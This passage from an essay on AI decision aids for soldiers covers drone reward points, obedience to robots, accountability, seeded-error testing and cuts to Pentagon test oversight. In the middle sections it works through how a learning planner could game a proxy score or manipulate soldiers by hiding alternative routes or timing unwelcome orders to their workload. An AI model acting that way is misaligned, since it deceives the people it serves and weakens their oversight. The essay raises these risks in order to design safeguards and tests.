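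At first an enemy infantryman was worth two points according to the minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, or three according to the Ukrainian outlet NV. Vehicles were worth far more, and NV reports that some crews chased armoured vehicles while enemy infantry came dangerously close, until the General Staff intervened. Fedorov raised the reward for infantry to six points and told Politico that this had doubled the number of enemies destroyed in a month, as Euromaidan Press reported. Officials later raised it to 12, with 25 for a drone operator, according to DroneXL (2025). On 4 December 2026, the ministry announced that short-range air-defence units would earn five times the usual points for hitting jet-powered attack drones (Laichter, 2026, *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*).

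Fedorov's claim is plausible, though other things may have changed in the same month. The repeated changes are better evidence that the points matter, since a ministry would be unlikely to keep adjusting numbers that crews ignored.

The scheme rewards strikes that crews can prove. One drone operator told NV that missions 10 or 15 kilometres behind the front didn't count if his unit could not confirm them. Suppose, again for illustration, that a distant fuel depot is worth 20 points and a nearby infantryman six, and that a crew has a 50 per cent chance of hitting either. If the crew can prove 10 per cent of its hits on the depot and 90 per cent of its hits on the infantryman, a flight against the depot earns one point on average and a flight against the infantryman earns 2.7. A crew that wants equipment therefore has reason to choose the infantryman, even if destroying the depot would do far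 more to stop the next attack.

A hit is also only a proxy for the damage commanders want. Averre (2026) reports in *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* that recorded drone hits rose from about 105,800 in January to 257,264 in October, but that a hit does not necessarily destroy the target.

Ukraine's commanders could see vehicles burning while infantry advanced, and crews could complain. An optimiser that used the same table of points would follow it more closely than the crews did, because no operator would break off to help the soldiers in the trench in front of him. Averre reports that Ukraine's strike records also help AI systems learn what works. If a developer trained a planner to maximise confirmed hits, the planner could also prefer targets that are easy to film.

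### Whether people obey machines

A bad instruction does harm only if someone follows it. The best-known experiment on whether people follow bad directions from a robot is *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), by Robinette, Li and colleagues. A robot guided 26 people to a meeting room, and half of them saw it navigate badly on the way. Smoke then filled the corridor and an alarm sounded. The robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit, and all 26 people followed it, though they could have left the way they came in. In smaller follow-up trials, most people did not leave the way they had come in, even when the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit.

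These people may have followed the robot because they thought it knew the building, which is reliance on its information. Obedience means doing something because the machine tells you to, even if you would rather not. Cormier, Newman and colleagues tested obedience in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013). Participants renamed files for up to 80 minutes and were prompted to continue if they tried to stop. Under a human experimenter, 86 per cent continued to the end, compared with 46 per cent under a small robot.

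In *Obedience to robot* (2023), Grzyb, Maj and Dolinski repeated a version of Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an experimenter tells participants to give what they believe are electric shocks to another person. Nine in ten participants pressed every switch, whether a humanoid robot or a person gave the instructions.

It is unclear why participants obeyed the robot less when the work was boring than when it seemed cruel. The tasks, robots and participants all differed, and the shock experiment was much shorter. In each case the robot represented a university, so some participants may have been obeying the researchers. A headset would likewise carry the authority of the army that issued it, and soldiers are trained to obey. However, the Israeli personnel described earlier were less willing to approve strikes based on information from an AI than from a human analyst. None of the published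 experiments described here had a machine give orders to soldiers in realistic danger, so it is not known how often they would obey.

### When obedience becomes part of the score

An optimiser that learns from results could pick up ways to make soldiers comply. This is an inference from how such systems work, and there is no documented military case. It could happen only if the system adjusts itself using records of past orders and scores better on its objective when soldiers follow them. A route planner with fixed weights and fixed wording could not learn this.

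Suppose a good route scores 10 if the squad leader takes it, but she accepts it only 60 per cent of the time, so its expected score is 6. A worse route scores 8 and she accepts it 90 per cent of the time, perhaps because it looks easier, so its expected score is 7.2. The system would learn to recommend the worse route. It could also change how it presents the good one. If hiding the alternatives raised her acceptance of the good route from 60 to 80 per cent, its expected score would rise from 6 to 8, and the system would learn to hide them.

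Overloaded people tend to accept advice without checking it, so an optimiser that could estimate a soldier's workload from body data might learn to send unwelcome orders when she was busiest. Wearable sensors measure workload poorly, but a learning system can use a weak signal if it has thousands of orders to learn from. It might also learn which soldiers stay calm under fire and keep giving them the dangerous routes, whereas a human sergeant would notice that it was someone else's turn.

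None of this requires the software to want power. The experiments on persuasive explanations, described earlier, found that wording can increase people's reliance on an AI without making their decisions more accurate, and an optimiser could find such wording.

A planner has one legitimate use for compliance data. If a squad leader often refuses to cross open ground, the plan for neighbouring squads should allow for that. Designers can permit this use while fixing the timing, wording and layout of orders in advance, so that the software cannot vary them. They can also keep all body data out of the planner. A contractor should not earn a bonus for high acceptance rates, because its engineers would then have the same incentive as the software.

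### Who answers for the order

The US Uniform Code of Military Justice punishes failure to obey a lawful order "issued by a member of the armed forces", which implies that an order must come from a person. On that reading, a planner's instruction to "take route A", delivered through a headset, is only information until someone with authority adopts it. But a commander could adopt every instruction in advance by telling his squad leaders to follow the planner. A squad leader who ignored the headset might then be disobeying the commander, even though the commander does not know the instruction exists.

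Taking instructions from an optimiser makes the duty to refuse unlawful orders harder to carry out. Under the US Manual for Courts-Martial, acting on orders is a defence unless the soldier knew they were unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known. A soldier who obeyed an instruction to shoot a farmer loading hay would not have that defence, whether a person or a machine issued it. But "take route A" looks harmless, even if the planner chose the route on the assumption that artillery would first flatten a farmhouse with a family inside. The squad leader would have no way to know that she was part of an unlawful attack. Her ignorance may protect her in court, but it does not protect the family, and it takes away her chance to object.

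Ringquist and Thompson argue that responsibility in war cannot pass to a machine. In their version of the trolley problem, an AI steers the trolley, which kills someone, and they conclude that a person who "only" designed the AI does not escape blame. Commanders who use such systems also have to understand how the systems shape decisions. This position is morally sound, but an investigator still has to work out which of perhaps fifty people chose the weight, accepted the old map or approved the planner for use.

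The last person to make a decision is the easiest to identify. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, for cases where the nearest human takes the blame for a system she had little control over. If a soldier dies, the squad leader can be blamed either for following an instruction she could have refused or for overruling a system that had considered a thousand routes. The log will record the second at which she decided, but may not record the meeting two years earlier at which somebody set *w* at 3.

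Setting a machine's objective can also make it easier for people to do things they would not do in person. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12 to 16 per cent were when they set a machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. Nobody who set a goal had to tell the lie themselves. Similarly, an official can lower an optimiser's penalty for risk without ever ordering a squad into danger, although sending a patrol into danger is very different from lying about a die for small sums.

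An optimiser's plan can lend authority to a choice that people have already made. *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) lists this "decision laundering" among the failures of war games run with language models. It argues that these games should not inform planning or doctrine without a safety case that others can audit.

### The case for letting software plan

Human planners have a *w* too, but it is unwritten and may change when they are tired, angry or afraid of a superior. A company commander might accept a 2 per cent risk for one squad in the morning and refuse it for another in the afternoon, without noticing. An optimiser applies the same weight to both squads, and anyone with access can read, debate and change that weight. The optimiser can also account for danger to civilians in every plan, which a hurried officer might forget to do.

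Coordination is another strong argument for using an optimiser. Three squads with ten possible routes each have 1,000 combinations of routes, and eight squads have 100 million. No staff can compare them all by hand, but software can find combinations in which the squads cover one another and nobody crosses another's line of fire. An order that looks odd to one squad leader may therefore make sense for the squads as a group.

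Some problems, such as the incoming rockets discussed earlier, also leave no time for anything else. Freedman describes missile defence as a problem AI handles well, because it is narrow and there is plenty of information. Choosing a route past a farm fits that description less well, and deciding whether to attack the farm hardly fits it at all.

The software's plan should therefore be compared with the plan a real staff would have produced in the same time. If human planners produce viable plans only about half the time, as they did in the third DASH trial, refusing the software's help also leads to deaths.

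### Safeguards at the farm

The squad leader needs to see the optimiser's trade-off in terms she can argue with, such as "Route A. Eight minutes faster than B, about four times the risk. House not assessed." She can read that in a few seconds and know what to look for. She doesn't need to see the full objective, with its weights and omissions, which belongs in a document that her commander has signed and a lawyer has read.

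| Safeguard | What it means for the squad leader | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Visible objective | She sees the time, the risk and what the planner left out | The figures look more precise than they are |
| Hard constraint | No route may pass an occupied house, however fast it is | The map doesn't show that the house is occupied |
| Alternatives | She sees a route that differs in kind, such as B | The software offers three versions of the same ditch |
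| Named issuer | The order carries the name of the officer who approved it | He approves hundreds without reading them |
| Refusal without penalty | She can decline and give a reason in a few words | Commanders quietly count refusals against her |

An optimiser will accept even a large penalty if the gain is larger, but a hard constraint rules an option out whatever the gain. If passing an occupied house adds 10 minutes to a route's score, the optimiser will still choose that route when it saves 11 minutes. A constraint would exclude the route however much time it saved. The drawback is that several constraints together may leave no permitted route. The software should then report that it has found none and hand the problem to a person, since relaxing a constraint without telling anyone turns it back into a penalty.

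Naming the officer who issues an instruction settles whether it is an order and gives the squad leader someone to call. This works only if the officer has time to think about each order, and like the target reviewers described earlier, he has less time for each one as the software produces more. An army without enough officers could have the software issue fewer orders and send the rest as non-binding suggestions.

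A refusal can endanger other squads even when she isn't punished for it, because they may be relying on her to be in the ditch. The headset should pass her refusal to them at once, and the planner should replan around it. Her commander should judge the refusal on what she could see and the information she had from the headset, regardless of whether route A turned out to be safe. If he punishes refusals, squad leaders may learn to accept the order on the display and then take a different route, leaving the squads on either side covering an empty ditch.

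## Testing the system with soldiers and monitoring it in use

Someone has to watch soldiers use the headset to find out whether a squad leader will read "House not assessed" before she steps into the ditch. Military testing has often stopped short of that. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) argue in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that it has concentrated on the machine's performance and neglected how the machine fits with its operators.

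Separate tests of the soldier and the software cannot fill the gap. In the first worked example, overload alone lowered the pair's accuracy by 16 percentage points, a drop that neither the squad leader's own score nor the software's would have predicted.

### Three scores on the same tasks

The test team needs to know how well soldiers do with their ordinary equipment, how well the software does by itself, and how well they do together:

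1. The team sets up scenes whose right answers it knows, using the vehicles and terrain that soldiers will meet.
2. It divides the scenes into two sets of equal difficulty. Half the soldiers use the headset for the first set and ordinary equipment for the second, and the others do the reverse, so nobody sees the same truck twice.
3. It runs recorded sensor data from the same scenes through the software with no soldier involved.
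4. It compares all three scores with pass marks that it set beforehand.

If soldiers alone are right 80 per cent of the time and the software 90 per cent, a score of 93 per cent for the pair means the soldiers catch some of the software's errors without rejecting much good advice. A score of 86 per cent means the headset helps, but soldiers would be right more often if they accepted every label. Their checks may still be worthwhile if they catch the worst errors, so the test team should count wrong "hostile" labels separately from wrong "civilian" ones. On some scenes, the test team can also ask soldiers for their own answer before the label appears, to distinguish automation bias from aversion.

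Small improvements are hard to detect. A simple comparison needs about 1,440 independent decisions with the headset, and as many without it, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 80 to 84 per cent.

### Tired soldiers and a silent machine

A rested soldier at a desk has attention to spare for checking the AI's output. In his article for the Modern War Institute, Hay proposes experiments at the Army's combat training centres that deliberately vary fatigue, stress and the pace of operations. He notes that the M1 Abrams tank has systems to keep it from overheating, and wants the Army to learn the equivalent limits for leaders who work with AI. His article argues for these experiments and reports no results, but random assignment to such conditions would show how much of a unit's extra errors came from lack of sleep.

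To test the headset, soldiers should carry full loads, move across real ground and answer radio calls while engines run nearby and the drone link drops out. Testing every combination of conditions would take too long, so a team could start with a rested group in good conditions and a tired group in the worst conditions it expects, then investigate any large difference between them.

DefenseScoop reported that Army Rangers tried Anduril's prototype at the company's own test site in Seattle, using headsets that still belonged to the company. Such a trial is useful for finding usability problems, such as an awkward button, but the decision to buy requires a trial whose conditions the supplier does not control.

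To catch errors of omission, the test must also include moments when the headset shows nothing, whether because nobody is there, the software has missed a gunman or the link has failed. The team can also cut the link while the squad leader is following a route and ask her to point to each of her soldiers and the nearest cover.

Almost any result can look acceptable to people who have already paid for the system, so they should set the pass marks first. Britain's rules for military AI, known as JSP 936, require something close to this. In UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), teams must define performance targets for the conditions of use and demonstrate them with a confidence that matches the risk. If the AI replaces or supplements an existing method, they must also consider that method's targets. Pass marks for the headset might look like this,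 with illustrative figures:

| Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Correct decisions | At least 4 points above ordinary equipment |
| Wrong "hostile" labels that soldiers act on | Below 1%, with 95% confidence |
| Correct labels that soldiers reject | Below 10% |
| Unmarked dangers that soldiers notice | At most 2 points below ordinary equipment |
| Loss of the link on the move | Squad leader locates all her soldiers within 30 seconds |

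### Seeding errors without giving the game away

The software may make too few mistakes in a trial to show how soldiers respond to them. The team can therefore insert wrong outputs on purpose, known as seeded errors. These should resemble the software's real mistakes, such as a "hostile" label on a farmer's pickup. Labeling a tractor as a helicopter would test very little. Soldiers need blank ammunition and a safety officer who knows which labels are false.

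If the system makes errors too often in a test, soldiers will be more watchful than they will be in use. In an experiment published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered pictures for tools, a task modelled on baggage screening. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. A test with many wrong labels could understate automation bias in the same way.

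Testing at a realistic error rate takes many labels. If the software gets one label in twenty wrong, a team needs about 6,000 labels to observe 300 errors. Making one in four wrong would reduce that to 1,200, but the soldiers would soon learn to doubt the headset. The software's own mistakes count towards the error rate, so the team should add only enough deliberate errors to bring the total to the rate it expects in use.

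Each soldier's response to the first error is the most informative, because she is on her guard once she has caught one. The team can let her work through a run of correct labels, insert one error and report responses to that first error separately. It can also run the exercise at two error rates. If soldiers catch 80 per cent of errors at the higher rate and 60 per cent at the lower one, they will probably catch no more than 60 per cent in service, where errors may be rarer still.

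### How many trials are enough

Let *p* be the chance that a soldier acts on a seeded wrong label. The chance that *n* independent trials produce no such mistake is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent, since a clean record would be even less likely if *p* were higher:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. To show that the rate is below 1 per cent, a team therefore needs about 300 trials without a mistake. Twenty trials without a mistake show only that the rate is below about 14 per cent. A group that followed wrong advice 8 per cent of the time, roughly the rate among the West Point cadets, would get through twenty trials without a mistake about one time in five.

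A good system can easily fail this test. If soldiers act on only 0.5 per cent of wrong labels, half the permitted rate, they have a 22 per cent chance of making no mistakes in 300 trials. A team that plans 1,000 trials can allow up to four mistakes and still show a rate below 1 per cent, and the same soldiers then pass 44 per cent of the time. The team must choose the larger test in advance, because the 95 per cent confidence level no longer holds if it adds trials after each failure until the result looks good.

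Repeated trials by the same soldiers count for less. Suppose one soldier in ten accepts every label and the other nine catch every error. A test of ten soldiers then has a 35 per cent chance of including nobody who accepts everything, and giving each soldier 30 seeded errors instead of three would not reduce that chance. A common approximation for the number of independent trials that a test is worth is

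*N* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*),

where *N* is the total number of trials, *k* is the number for each soldier and *ρ* measures how alike one soldier's responses are, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical responses. With *ρ* at an illustrative 0.2, 300 clean trials give these results:

| Soldiers | Seeded errors each | Worth in independent trials | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 1.0% |
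| 100 | 3 | 214 | 1.4% |
| 30 | 10 | 107 | 2.8% |
| 10 | 30 | 44 | 6.8% |

A test without mistakes can't be used to estimate *ρ*, so the team has to take a value from earlier trials or assume a high one. Soldiers in the same squad also influence one another, and 300 trials with the same five trucks mostly show how people respond to those five trucks.

The Army could reach these numbers. If each of the 170 headsets that Anduril plans to deliver went to a different soldier and each soldier met three seeded errors, the 510 trials would be equivalent to about 364 independent ones. If nobody made a mistake, that would be enough to show a rate below 1 per cent, while counting only each soldier's first seeded error would give an upper bound of 1.8 per cent.

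### What to log, and how to read it

A trial lasts a few weeks. Afterwards, soldiers gain experience, the software changes and the enemy adapts, so an army also needs records from daily use. Each entry should include what the system showed, the software version, the age of the data, the state of the link, what the user did and how long she took. Someone then has to add what turned out to be true. The headset can record a tap that accepts a route but not whether the squad leader believed a label, so some reliance will be visible only in exercises.

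| Change in the log | Harmless explanation | Worrying explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users accept faster | Practice | They no longer read the evidence | Compare with the time needed to read it |
| Fewer overrides | The system has improved | Users check less | Seeded errors |
| More confirmed errors | More people are looking for errors | The system has got worse | Check a random sample each month |
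| Two users rarely disagree | The cases are clear | Both accept everything | Give both the same seeded errors |

Agreement between users can be especially misleading, because two reviewers who each accept 95 per cent of recommendations at random, without examining them, will still agree about 90 per cent of the time.

Confirmed errors give a biased picture because people investigate some outcomes more than others. Someone may examine a truck after a strike, but rarely one that drove away after a reviewer rejected it as a target. Checking a random sample of accepted and rejected recommendations would correct much of this bias, provided the checkers do not know what the first reviewer decided.

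An override rate mixes two quantities. With *m*, *a* and *r* as before (the table below spells them out), the override rate is

*m*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *m*)*r*.

Suppose it falls from 9.6 to 5.1 per cent in six months. Either of the last two rows could explain the fall (the figures are illustrative):

| | Right (*m*) | Right ones accepted (*a*) | Wrong ones rejected (*r*) | Override rate | Errors that get through |
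|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 96% | 60% | 9.6% | 4.0% |
| Better software | 98% | 96% | 60% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Less checking | 90% | 97% | 24% | 5.1% | 7.6% |

The override rate is the same in both cases, but more than nine times as many errors get through in the second. A test with 50 seeded errors would show which case applies, since users would catch about 30 if the software had improved and about 12 if they had stopped checking.

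Airport X-ray systems use a similar method, inserting pictures of weapons into images of real bags and recording whether the screener notices. On a real patrol, though, a false "hostile" label could get a farmer killed, so the headset should carry seeded errors only in exercises. A headquarters can use a practice queue that has no connection to any weapon but looks like the live one, since reviewers may behave differently if they can tell the two apart.

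### When to retrain, restrict or withdraw

Decisions about a faulty system are easier if commanders have agreed in advance what will prompt them.

| Response | Possible trigger | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the users | They catch 15 points fewer seeded errors, and the software performs as before | Practice with failures, then another test |
| Restrict the system | Labels for one vehicle type or district fall below the commander's threshold | The headset describes those vehicles without calling them hostile |
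| Withdraw it | The pair does worse than soldiers alone, or nobody can explain a serious error | Soldiers return to ordinary equipment |

Small samples will set off some of these triggers by chance. If 5 per cent of labels are wrong, a check of 20 labels will find three or more wrong ones about one time in 13. A restriction is easy to reverse, so a commander can impose one on so little evidence and order a larger check. Withdrawal is more disruptive, and it is safe only if soldiers have kept practising without the headset.

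JSP 936 requires the owners of an operational system to take it out of use if it behaves outside its acceptable bounds, until officials at the right level have reviewed it. Under the Pentagon's main manual on this kind of testing, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), test organisations support ways to return a fielded system to an earlier version or a safer mode, and programme managers must set criteria for testing it again after fielding. Neither document gives numbers, so each programme has to set its own.

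JSP 936 requires teams to test old behaviour as well as new when they retrain an AI, and to involve users in testing updates. A full trial needs 300 seeded errors, so running one for every fortnightly release would take 7,800 a year, which is impractical. Instead, a supplier can run each version on the same stored scenes overnight, and soldiers can then test only the vehicle types on the list of changes. A full trial is necessary when the headset gives a new kind of advice or presents existing advice differently, because soldiers may then rely on it differently even if its accuracy is unchanged.

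### What the Pentagon requires, and who checks

The Pentagon manual covers operational testing, in which ordinary users try equipment under realistic conditions. It requires a strategy for evaluating human-machine teaming, and test data the developer has never seen. Testers must assess whether users can predict and interpret the system's actions. They must also assess whether users can recognise and react to unexpected actions, which is the requirement closest to a test of reliance.

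But the manual's list of measures does not include how often users follow wrong advice or reject correct advice. It includes "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system", which would be satisfied even if soldiers completely trusted a bad headset. "Workload" there means how much work the system can handle, though the manual elsewhere calls for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) goes further by including calibrated trust among the things to test, but it is guidance for an earlier stage of development.

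The manual also does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning until test methods mature. It therefore excludes a language model that interprets spoken orders and a planner that learned its tactics in a simulator. The gap could soon matter for headsets. Barnett told DefenseScoop that Anduril is working on voice activation and sees a lot of promise in soldiers wearing frontier AI models.

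A programme office can still measure reliance. The manual's list is open-ended, so testers can add the rates of automation bias and aversion to the teaming strategy. It is less certain that anyone outside the programme will insist on this. DOT&E, the testing office that reported on IVAS, provides the independent check, but the defence secretary ordered deep cuts to it in May 2025.

The figures in a table in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office, add up to 89 authorised civilian posts at the testing office before the cuts, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026. The land warfare team, which would presumably cover an infantry headset, went from 19 posts to four and then five. A letter to the defence secretary from critics in Congress, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), gives a starting total of 126, citing another page of the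 same audit. The number of programmes that the testing office oversees fell from 265 to 173.

The Pentagon says the cuts will save money. GAO found that they had streamlined some processes, but also that the remaining staff had too much work and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls" (Breaking Defense, *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 2026). Programmes on a faster route to fielding get even less scrutiny. According to the letter, only 15 of roughly 110 were on the oversight list in February 2026.

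Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, also reported that the office had removed all its public reports from its website. Its promised coverage of the new headset programme may therefore be unavailable to people who want to compare it with the IVAS results. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reported that a separate Pentagon office, which oversees responsible use of AI, had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February.

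### Britain's rules and the legal review of weapons

JSP 936 pays more attention to the user than the Pentagon manual does. It treats training as a way for people to calibrate their trust, and calls for that training to include unusual cases that strain the human-machine team. It also recommends that teams identify an operator's other sources of information to understand how far the AI may influence her. However, an operator may have a map and rarely consult it, and the directive does not require a test of whether she follows wrong advice.

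According to a footnote, the ministry's existing human-factors standards do not specifically address AI, and the cover note describes much of the directive as an "aiming point". Part 2 may contain more detail, but *Supporting Resources*, a page for defence project teams, says it is not available to the general public. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society has begun work on a standard for testing people and AI together, but the standard is still at the outline stage, according to the society's *Proposed Standard*.

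When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the state to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article binds Britain but not the United States, whose own policy requires legal reviews of weapons. An armed drone clearly needs a review, but states have not agreed whether a headset that only labels trucks does. A label that leads soldiers to fire could reasonably count as part of a method of warfare.

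Article 36 does not prescribe any test. The International Committee of the Red Cross's commentary bases the review on the weapon's normal use, as the state expects it at the time of evaluation, and for a headset that includes how soldiers respond to its mistakes. Suppose the software wrongly labels 40 civilian trucks in every thousand vehicles as hostile. Two of those trucks are in danger of attack if soldiers catch 38 of the errors, and 30 are if they catch only ten. The software's accuracy is the same in both cases, so a lawyer who sees only that figure cannot tell them apart. She should ask for the results of the seeded-error trials, and ask again when an update or a new district changes them.
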